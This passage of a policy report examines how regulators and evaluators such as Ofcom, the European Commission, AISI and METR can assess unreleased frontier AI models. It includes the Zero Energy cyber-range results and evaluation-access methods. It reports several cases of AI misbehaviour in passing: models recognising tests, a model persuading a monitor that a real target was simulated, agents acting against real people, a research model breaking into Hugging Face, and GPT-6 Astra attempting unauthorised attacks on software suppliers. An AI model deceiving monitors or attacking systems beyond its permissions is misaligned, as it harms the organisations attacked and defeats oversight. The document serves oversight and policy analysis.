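The power to make a recipient generate information applies to both companies, so on a plain reading either could have to run Ofcom's test. Ofcom infers its testing power from a subsection about information "generated by a service", and a company could argue that a model in a laboratory is not a service, so the power does not cover it. The argument has some force, but the words "obtain or generate" have no such limit.

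Live viewing is more difficult to require. Company B can refuse, because Ofcom cannot require it from anyone in group (f). Company A can object that the power covers systems "used by a service", and that its chatbot will not use the new model until week 8. The objection would be weaker if Company A were already trying out the model with a small group of customers.

Company A would commit an offence by ignoring the notice only if the notice related to its search service, so Ofcom would be wise to ask about the coming upgrade to the chatbot rather than about the model in general. Company B would commit no offence by ignoring the notice, and Ofcom could not make it name a responsible manager. Ofcom could still take enforcement action of its own against Company B, though this might have little effect on a company with no offices or customers in Britain.

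Even a valid notice might not produce an answer before the model is released. If Ofcom sent a draft at the start of week 3, allowed two weeks for comments and then gave the company three weeks to reply, the answer would arrive at the start of week 8, when the model was due for release. Ofcom can move faster by skipping the draft or asking for the simplest information first. But it would need to know in week 3 that the model existed, and developers often don't disclose that.

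Ofcom could probably get Company A's existing results on illegal content, and has a fair case for requiring a new test on the same subject. It has a weak case for asking either company about hacking or about how a model behaves during internal use. The planned regulations would help Ofcom with some companies, such as a developer whose only product is a standalone chatbot. That developer is in much the same position as Company B today, and would move closer to Company A's once its chatbot came under the Act. Neither company would have to tell Ofcom anything more about risks unrelated to illegal content or priority offences.

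### Powers in Europe, Australia and the United States

The European Commission has stronger powers than Ofcom in some respects, but over fewer companies. Under the Digital Services Act, it supervises platforms and search engines that it has designated as "very large" because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 67 lets it demand information from these companies, and from other businesses only if they may reasonably be aware of information about an actual or suspected breach. The Commission could therefore ask a model's developer about a platform that it suspected of breaking the law, but could not ask Company B about a model that no platform had adopted. Ofcom could at least try to ask, by citing research as its purpose.

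During an inspection under Article 69, the Commission can require a company to give access to its IT systems and algorithms and explain how they work. Under Article 72, it can order a designated platform or search engine to provide access to its databases and algorithms as part of routine monitoring, and can appoint outside experts to help. This access could be much more useful than watching an employee share a screen. But it is for monitoring compliance with the Digital Services Act, so the Commission would have the same trouble as Ofcom in connecting a dangerous but unreleased model to a duty. The Commission can also fine businesses other than platforms for giving misleading answers to an Article 67 request.

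Australia's eSafety Commissioner relies on transparency notices, which can be one-off or recurring and require a provider to report on how far it met the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations during a stated period. Australian law covers a wider range of online services than the British Act and can already apply to standalone chatbots. In October 2025 eSafety sent notices to four companies that make AI companions, including Character.AI, asking how they protected children. The expectations include taking reasonable steps to build safety into the design of generative AI features, so a report may cover some work from before a launch. But the notices go to providers of services and look back over a reporting period, so they would not let eSafety examine Company B's model in week 3.

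The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can investigate unfair or deceptive practices by most kinds of business, not only online content services. It can demand documents and compel testimony, and in 2026 it issued subpoenas about AI safety incidents.

Ofcom would have the most difficulty questioning Company A about safety incidents. The FTC could ask, for example, whether a company had told customers that its safeguards worked when its own records of an internal test showed otherwise. That question could cover a model that nobody outside the company had used. The FTC would still have to connect the question to a possible unfair or deceptive practice, and its subpoenas obtain documents and testimony, not new tests. If Company B had no customers and had made no public claims about safety, the FTC would have much less to investigate.

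## Duties that already apply before a launch

Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that most British regulators check compliance after release, but some of the duties they enforce begin earlier, and companies must meet them whether or not a regulator asks. The Online Safety Act requires a company to assess the risks of a significant change before making it, and the Digital Services Act has a similar rule for the largest platforms. Data protection law can require an assessment before a company starts training a model. In China, a content regulator decides whether a chatbot can be released to the public.

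### Assessing risk before a change

Section 9 of the Online Safety Act requires providers of user-to-user services to assess how likely their users are to encounter illegal content and how criminals might use the service. Providers must also assess the effects of any significant change to the service's design or operation before making it. Search services have an equivalent duty, and services that children are likely to use must also assess the risks to children.

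The provider must then manage the risks it identified in its latest assessment. Because a company must deal with any serious problem it finds with a planned feature, it has a reason not to search thoroughly.

The Act doesn't define "significant". Ofcom's guidance is that companies should consider, among other things, whether a change affects a large share of users, affects children or other vulnerable people, or weakens existing safety measures. Adding an image generator to a social network would almost certainly count. Replacing the model behind an existing chatbot probably would too, if the new model can produce things the old one couldn't.

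Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (Regulation (EU) 2022/2065) requires very large platforms and search engines to assess their "systemic risks" every year and before they deploy any function "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

| | Online Safety Act | Digital Services Act, Article 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | User-to-user and search services of any size | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
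| What triggers a new assessment | A significant change to the service | A new function likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks |
| Which harms count | Illegal content, use of the service for priority offences, and content harmful to children | Illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children and well-being |
| Who sees the result | Ofcom, if it asks | The Commission and a national regulator |
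| Does the company need approval? | No | No |

Ofcom may not know that a British risk assessment exists. Its freedom of information response, *Enforcement action against X Twitter under the Online Safety Act*, confirms that companies must complete these assessments but need not submit them unless Ofcom formally asks. Under the Act, the largest services, known as Category 1, are an exception and must send Ofcom a copy of each assessment record once Ofcom has put them on a register.

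The European Commission's *Q&A audit reports under Digital Services Act* says European platforms must send in their assessments "without undue delay upon completion", including those they carry out before launching a new function. The Commission has since said more plainly that it must receive the report before the launch.

But neither law makes the company wait for a reply, so it could launch the feature the same day it finishes its assessment. The company also first decides whether a change is big enough to need an assessment, and if the regulator would disagree, it may not find out until the feature is in use.

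### TikTok Lite

TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain in spring 2024. Its rewards programme gave adults points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for things like Amazon vouchers. The Commission thought the programme might be addictive, and worried that children would use it because TikTok didn't seem to check ages effectively.

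Lacourt's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok* (2024) records that on 17 April the Commission asked TikTok to submit its risk assessment within 24 hours. TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings on the grounds that TikTok might have breached Article 34, by launching its rewards programme without an assessment, and Article 35, which requires platforms to reduce the risks they find. CDE Almería's *European Commission initiates second formal procedure against TikTok* (2024) reproduces the announcement. The Commission ordered TikTok to produce the assessment by the next day, with fines of up to 1% of its annual turnover if it failed to reply. It also said it intended to suspend the programme across the EU while it investigated, and gave TikTok until 24 April to argue against the suspension.

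TikTok itself suspended the programme on 24 April, a week after the first request. On 5 August the Commission accepted its promise to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to get round the withdrawal by launching a similar one. The promise became legally binding, so breaking it would itself breach the Digital Services Act. The Commission closed the case without a fine. The proceedings had lasted 105 days, and the case was the first the Commission had closed under the Act (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024).

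TikTok launched without sending the Commission an assessment, so the duty did not stop the launch, but it made the Commission's case much easier. Showing that a rewards programme is addictive could take years of research and expert debate. To open proceedings, the Commission needed only to point out that TikTok could not produce the required assessment.

The Commission could also credibly threaten to order a temporary suspension, and TikTok could easily switch the programme off. Once it stopped, users could no longer earn points. A suspension would work much less well for a model whose weights were already on thousands of other people's computers.

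### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. His social network, X, has used it since 2024 for tasks that include generating text and images and adding context to users' posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that they could ask Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. This produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

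Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) lists the grounds, which included the duties to assess the risk of illegal content and to protect users from it, and the equivalent duties towards children. Ofcom also wanted to know whether X had updated its assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). The British duty to assess the risk of illegal content took effect only on 16 March 2025, so it could cover later changes to Grok, such as new image-editing features, but not its arrival on X the year before.

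Three days after the investigation opened, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but kept investigating. It's hard to say how much the investigation influenced X's decision, because X was also facing worldwide publicity and pressure from other governments.

By 14 October, Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content. It had found that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, but X had fixed this problem, which was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom made no finding on X's duties towards children. Nine months after opening the case, it had not issued a provisional notice, which would set out the duties it believed X had broken.

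The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. One question, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), is whether X had assessed Grok's functions and sent a report before deploying them. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* gives the legal grounds as Articles 34 and 35, which also featured in the TikTok case, and Article 42, which covers reporting. The case was still open on 3 December, 311 days later.

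Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that X had published three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act without mentioning Grok as a possible risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". After examining how Grok and X are connected, Vergnolle concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", so X should have assessed it under Article 34. X could argue that Grok is a separate product from another company, and the Commission has not yet decided the question. If the Commission agrees with Vergnolle, other platforms will find it harder to justify leaving a chatbot out of their reports on the grounds that a sister company built it.

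British law has a similar problem with the boundary between X and xAI. The Act covers Grok's images when people share them on X, but Ofcom's investigation did not include xAI because the Act has a gap for standalone chatbots. The duty to assess a significant change therefore fell on X, which added Grok to its social network, rather than on xAI, which trained Grok and knew most about what it could do.

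Ofcom also cannot make the kind of quick threat that worked against TikTok. It can ask a court to block a service only while that service is breaking the law. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety group, wrote to a House of Lords committee in October that even an interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, suggested that the committee consider a new power that would let Ofcom require a provider to take temporary action in urgent cases.

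In both the TikTok and Grok cases, the product reached the public first and the duty gave regulators grounds to act afterwards. But if a company assessed a feature and dropped it because of the result, regulators would have nothing to investigate and the public would probably not hear about it. The duties may well have stopped some launches this way, though nobody outside the companies can say how many. The two cases do show that the duty is weak against a company that skips the assessment or leaves the risky part out of it.

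### Testing models for child sexual abuse images

The obvious way to test whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse images is to ask it for some. But in Britain, making or possessing such images is illegal in all contexts, so a tester whose request succeeded could be committing a serious crime. Most companies therefore relied on "indirect and imperfect methods", according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A tester might examine the training data or check whether the model could produce legal images with similar features, and estimate from that whether it could produce illegal ones.

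In November 2025 the government proposed a legal defence for authorised testers. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) describes new clauses for the Crime and Policing Bill that would also cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Opening the debate on 27 November, Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, told the Lords that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" from testing (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

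Ministers choose who may test. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities like the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds child abuse images online and helps get them removed. The IWF welcomed the change in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025), saying the existing restrictions made it hard to check products without risking an offence.

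The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* describes a measure that lets authorised testers examine models before release. The testing is voluntary, though The Decoder reported that child protection groups wanted to make it compulsory. The measure gives testers a defence against prosecution but doesn't require developers to hand over their models. A charity could test a public image generator on its own initiative, but it would need the developer's permission to test an unreleased one, much as AISI does.

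The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is now law, but ministers are bringing it into force in stages, and only certain provisions started on 29 June. A tester needs both the defence to be in force and authorisation from ministers, so Royal Assent alone did not make it safe for the IWF or a developer to begin testing.

The same Act is stricter about models optimised to make child sexual abuse images. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the Act makes the models themselves illegal. Unlike most of the duties in the Online Safety Act, this offence applies to a model whether or not anyone offers it as a service. Testing still matters because the offence is narrow. A general-purpose model that could produce the same images as an unintended by-product of its training would not be "optimised" for them.

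### Data protection before training

Data protection law already applies earlier than online safety law. A company must carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment covers what the company plans to do with the data, why it needs to, what the risks are and how it will reduce them. If a model will learn from personal data on a large scale, the company should do the assessment before training it.

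If the assessment shows a high risk that the company can't reduce, the company must consult the ICO before it starts. The ICO has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or 14 in complex cases. A company that thinks it has reduced the risk enough doesn't have to consult, so the ICO depends on the company's own judgement here too.

The ICO cannot veto a launch, as Malcolm said, but it can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully. A company that knows this may prefer to delay its launch. Malcolm also told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that working with engineers at the start of development is among the most effective things the ICO does.

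Data protection regulators have delayed AI training and a product launch even though neither needed their approval. In June 2024 the ICO asked Meta to pause its plan to train AI models on British users' Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta agreed, and resumed about three months later after making it easier for people to object. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not seen an impact assessment. Google launched Bard in the EU the following month.

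These interventions are the best evidence that regulators don't act only after the fact. But both delays were short, and neither concerned the model's capabilities. Malcolm acknowledged that even familiar data protection rights are hard to apply to models. For example, people can ask a company to delete their personal data, but the company can't simply delete what a model has learned, so it may have to rely on filters.

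### China's filing system

In China, a content regulator can control the release of AI services. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise people. The authorities apply this description to most public chatbots.

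In China, a company can't open a generative AI service to the public until it completes a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. This process is stricter than the one under the older rules on algorithms, which let a company file within ten working days after a service starts. The company sends its local CAC office a security assessment, its lists of blocked words and its test questions, among other documents. Officials review these and can test the model themselves before passing the application to the CAC's national office.

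Baidu, for example, unveiled its Ernie Bot chatbot in March 2023, but only invited users could try it. The public got access on 31 August, after the authorities had cleared it. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed the process, so the CAC seems to have had enough staff to run it on a large scale.

A technical document from February 2024, later the basis for a national standard, lists 31 risks that the security assessment should measure, in five groups. The largest groups cover discrimination, breaches of "core socialist values" and violations of other people's rights. Breaches of socialist values include inciting people to overthrow the state and promoting terrorism or pornography. The other two groups cover commercial misconduct and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

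The company or an outside assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A separate test uses questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. Another uses questions the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of them. This limit is meant to stop companies from passing by making a model refuse everything.

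These tests concern what a chatbot tells the public. A model could pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. That might be tolerable if the answers are rude or politically awkward, but not if they are working instructions for a biological weapon. The document tells companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for its use in malware and in biological or chemical weapons, but sets no test or pass mark for these dangers.

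China's Interim Measures don't cover internal deployment. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could therefore use a new model to write code and run experiments for a year without filing anything. The authorities may learn about the model in other ways, but this law gives them no power to approve it.

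Chinese officials also use the system to control political speech, which is a good reason for other countries not to copy the tests. But the power to delay a release doesn't depend on those tests. A regulator could make a developer wait while it checked whether a model could help someone build a weapon, without testing what the model says about the government.

### Applying these duties to frontier risk

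The main advantage of a duty to assess risk before acting is that a regulator doesn't have to prove that anything is dangerous. This would be even more useful for frontier models than it was for TikTok Lite, because the evidence about a new model's abilities is uncertain and the developer holds most of it. A regulator can easily identify a missing assessment, but it would need enough expertise, and perhaps enough access to the model, to tell that the developer had asked the wrong questions in a poor one.

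A defined change could also work as a trigger, but it would have to be a different one. In the eight-week example, Company A would need to assess its chatbot before adding the new model in week 8. The change that worries frontier safety researchers happens in week 1, when staff begin using the model for real work. Anthropic already treats that moment as important. It carried out a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, although no British online safety duty required the review.

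Later changes would be harder to define. If a developer gives its model permission to start training runs, the risk may rise sharply without any change to the model itself. In Kwon and Casper's example, a developer retrains its model a little every day, so each update may look insignificant. A law could name particular events, such as the first internal use or a new permission, and also require a fresh assessment at fixed intervals. The Digital Services Act already does both, requiring an assessment every year and another before any critical change.

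The definition of harm fits much less well. Most of the rules in this section concern what people see, share or generate, or what a company does with their personal data. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, no user saw any harmful content. The Digital Services Act comes closest to covering such a case because its list of systemic risks includes public security. If a platform added a chatbot that could attack other companies' systems, the Commission could reasonably ask the platform to assess that danger. But the danger would have to come from the platform's service, its related systems or how people used them, so the Act wouldn't cover a research prototype that only the developer's staff can run.

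Because the duty attaches to a service, it also sometimes falls on the wrong company. X had to assess Grok because X runs a social network, while xAI, which could have tested the model months earlier, had no equivalent duty to Ofcom. Company B would be in xAI's position if it trained a frontier model, used it internally and sold it to a platform. The British duty to assess illegal content would begin only with the platform. By then Company B's staff might have been using the model for months, and the platform would have to assess a system it had not built and might not be able to examine.

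## How an unreleased model is tested and what access that takes

An outside organisation that wants to know what a new model can do has to use it, often for days or weeks, with help from the company that built it. AISI and private evaluators such as METR do this by agreement with developers. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4.

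### The steps of an evaluation

The tester and the developer first agree on which dangers to test for, which version of the model to test, how long the testing will last, and what the tester may publish. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of hacking, scheming, deception, planning for laboratory work and the ability to complete long tasks alone. OpenAI lets the outside teams use their own methods, but a team that has agreed to test hacking will learn nothing about the model's abilities in biology. METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models than the earlier o1, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported, and METR thought more effort would have produced higher scores.

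The developer then gives testers access to the model, usually through an online connection to a copy on its own servers. For o3, OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints (snapshots saved during development) and the final launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). An early checkpoint gives testers more time, but it isn't quite the model the public will get.

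Testers next try to draw out everything the model can do, a step called elicitation. They give it suitable tools, try different instructions and let it attempt each task many times. If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, a single attempt will miss the ability 90% of the time. Ten attempts will still miss it about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), and testers need 29 attempts to bring that below 5%.

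Models also do better when they are allowed longer attempts. AISI measures the length of an attempt in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It allowed some older models 10 million tokens per attempt at a simulated cyberattack, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 100 million. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more. A test score is therefore closer to the minimum a model can do than the maximum. Mythos Preview also failed a simulation called Cooling Tower, which focused on the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers along the way, so AISI didn't conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

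Testers assess a model's safeguards separately from its capabilities. They act as hostile customers and see how much effort it takes to make the model help with something it should refuse. A very capable model with strong safeguards may be safer to release than a weaker model with poor ones, so the release decision needs both results.

The tester usually reports to the developer first, which gives the company a chance to fix problems before launch. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament dated 28 April, Narayan (2026) said that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that its findings had led to "tangible changes" before deployment. The answer gave no examples, so readers couldn't judge how large those changes were.

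If the model changes, the tester has to test it again. After testing Mythos Preview before its deployment, AISI received a newer checkpoint, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber simulations, including Cooling Tower. Anyone relying on the first round of tests would have underestimated the newer checkpoint. In the eight-week example, a tester might receive an early version in week 3 and the final one in week 7, which would leave a week to repeat the most important tests.

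### Levels of access

How much a tester can find out depends on what the developer provides.

| Access | What the tester can do | What it can help answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Send requests with the safeguards on | What could a customer get from the model? | What the model could do without safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | Send the same requests to a model that rarely refuses | How good is it at hacking or biology? | Whether a customer could get the same help |
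| Reasoning records | Read what the model writes to itself as it works | Did it solve the task or cheat? Did it suspect a test? | Whether the written reasoning is the real reason for its behaviour |
| Internal parameters | Examine or change the model's weights | Is it holding back an ability? | How the company uses the model |
| Documents and staff | Read internal records and question engineers | What permissions does the model have? Have there been incidents? | Anything the company has never looked for |

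Testers with deeper access still need the simpler kinds. A tester with a full copy of the parameters could study the model for months without learning that the company had let the model start training runs. Someone who had read every internal document might still not know how easily a customer could get around the safeguards.

A model's reasoning records can show that it recognised a test, in which case its good behaviour may be a poor guide to how it acts in use. But the records can also mislead, as Anthropic found when one of its monitors accepted a model's argument that a real target was simulated.

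For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company let METR use its most capable internal models and read the models' full reasoning. The companies also gave METR unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally, but they decided which parts METR could disclose. METR assessed the companies rather than particular products, and designed the assessment to be repeated at intervals whether or not anyone was launching a model. Such an assessment could cover a research prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face, which a test tied to a launch would miss.

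### A simulated company network

In one test, AISI had two OpenAI models try to break into its hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks. On 1 December 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both had succeeded.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate sections for corporate, management and research systems, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection on individual computers. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, which contained weaknesses arranged in sequence for an attacker to find, Zero Energy had no deliberate way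 in. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether a model could find a way in by itself.

Each model started on a computer connected to the network, but the model had no login details for that network. It had to take control of the research section by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave it that objective and no further help.

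GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models worked out how parts of the network behaved, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges.

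The test conditions favoured the models. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so a regulator can't infer from the results what a customer could make them do. No security team was watching the network. AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in setting up the network also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing computers.

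AISI thought the models might also have done better with better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide, and it didn't measure how much they would help a human attacker. The range was smaller and tidier than most real networks, and it had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. The test is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can find its own way through a carefully defended network, but it doesn't show that the model can break into any company for $168. AISI said it supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

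The public learned the results after both models were on sale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the company released that model in September, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. AISI may have run the tests and told OpenAI the results earlier. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours would take about eight days in sequence, or less if AISI ran several at once, so they could have fitted into the weeks before a launch. The NCSC's advice to organisations to revisit their risk assessments came with the published results. Earlier publication would have given them more time to prepare, but it might also have told attackers which model to try first.

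### Why a document request is not enough

If Ofcom had asked OpenAI for all its records on GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability, it would have received results only from tests that had already been run. It would have received the Zero Energy results only if AISI had already run that test and shared the results with OpenAI. The method of attack would have been even harder to find in those records, because the models devised parts of it during the test.

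Ofcom's power to require new tests works well for questions with a clear measure, such as how often a chatbot refuses an illegal request. It works much less well for hacking tests, because the result depends on how hard the testers try. A company could follow Ofcom's instructions exactly, give the model mediocre tools and a small budget, and honestly report a low score. An official on a video call would have had to watch 15 hours of a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run and understand the attack well enough to notice what the company had left out.

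Even specialists with very good access can struggle to interpret the evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. An official who received the same evidence in reply to a notice, without being able to test the models or question the engineers, would probably understand it less well.

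A regulator that wants to understand an unreleased model needs documents as well as testing, because testing cannot show who has access to the model inside the company or whether it has already caused an incident. Documents also help testers decide where to look.

### AISI's capacity and Ofcom's

The computing for the Zero Energy test was cheap, at about $2,000 for 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median price. Building the range was more expensive because it took outside specialists and advice from the NCSC, and AISI needs new ranges as models solve the old ones. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. By December, two models had beaten Zero Energy. AISI also has a set of 95 shorter hacking tasks, and it built the advanced ones with the security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, according to The Decoder's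 *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

The British government said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that AISI's testing team was the biggest of any government-backed AI body. By headcount alone, Ofcom's team is at least comparable. Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom had about 100 technology experts and 60 in AI and machine learning, but he didn't say whether the 60 were among the 100. Ofcom's total could therefore be between about 100 and 160, compared with more than 100 technical staff at AISI.

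But Ofcom's experts support a regulator that oversees broadcasting, telecoms and post as well as online services, whereas evaluating frontier AI is AISI's main job. Someone good at assessing a recommendation algorithm won't necessarily know how to build a realistic company network or judge a novel attack on one.

Ofcom would also need somewhere safe to run such tests. In July, AISI's agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI then changed the security of its evaluations, and on 1 October it published an update on those changes and "the work that remains". If the government's most experienced testers were still working on containment, a regulator starting from scratch should expect to spend considerable time and money on it.

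Testers depend on developers throughout a test. AISI can't switch off OpenAI's safeguards itself, so OpenAI must have provided or authorised the versions used in Zero Energy. Testers may also need the developer to explain strange results, fix a broken connection or provide a newer checkpoint. A developer could obstruct a test by answering slowly. Ofcom could hire more people and rent more computers, but it would still need this cooperation or a legal power strong enough to replace it.

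### The White House's request

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, a request that became public on 24 September 2026. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

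It is reasonable for a government to want that, since a model that can find unknown weaknesses in software might find them in American military systems. The official's account of a long-standing policy is harder to reconcile with AISI's testing of Mythos Preview before its deployment in April, though American agencies may have seen the model first.

Kelly counted two occasions in September when Anthropic did not submit a new model to AISI. AISI could still try Claude Opus 5.5 once it was public. Not receiving Mythos 5.1 mattered more because Anthropic offered that model only to a group of American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to it.

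AISI continued to test models that were already available. On 28 September it published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Findings like this are useful after a launch, but they come too late to change what the first customers receive.

The dispute seems to have been short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters asked the administration, OpenAI and Anthropic for comment but got no immediate reply, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). OpenAI's cooperation on Zero Energy is consistent with that report but doesn't prove that AISI again sees every important model before launch.

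The two newspaper reports appeared seventeen days apart, and several models launched during September without AISI's usual tests. These launches broke no British law, because none gave AISI a right of access to the models. Even a legal right might not have secured that access, since a company could then have faced a British order to share a model and an American request to withhold it.

### Assessors inside the companies

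Some evaluators now work inside the companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they could check the company's safety practices, report incidents and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. The team's six members have company equipment and office space and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

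Having outside evaluators work inside the company suits unreleased models much better than a test just before a launch. An evaluator there in week 1 could see staff start to use a new model, ask what permissions it had and return when those permissions changed. If METR had been there in January, it might have noticed the break-in that Anthropic didn't find until August, though six people can't read hundreds of millions of transcripts either.

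Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR's report of 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, was an early test of these terms. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that might help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The report included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, although some items were hard to describe without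 revealing confidential information.

Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerned, which is more than they learn from most company safety reports. They still have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence. A regulator could read all of it in confidence, but Ofcom has no role in the arrangement.

OpenAI followed in mid-November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo had already tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release for deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with earlier checkpoints, according to Apollo's *Scheming research* list. Transluce and Goodfire study what happens inside AI models, work that can benefit from access to the models' parameters.

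Each of the four works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay could matter as much as a redaction. If an assessor finished a worrying report in week 6 and agreed to wait three weeks, the public would read it a week after the launch. OpenAI would have known about the problem in time to act before the launch, but nobody outside the company could have pressed it to do so.

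In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it was not, because METR was too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it gave. Gyges was writing after Amodei's promise but before METR's team started. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thought an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside from an audit.

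METR publicised the redactions, which is some evidence that it can be frank about a company it depends on for access. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that some governments place inside banks, but those supervisors work for a body with legal powers over the bank. METR can tell Anthropic that a model is too dangerous to use and publish that conclusion, but it can't make Anthropic stop using the model.

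## What only monitoring after release can show

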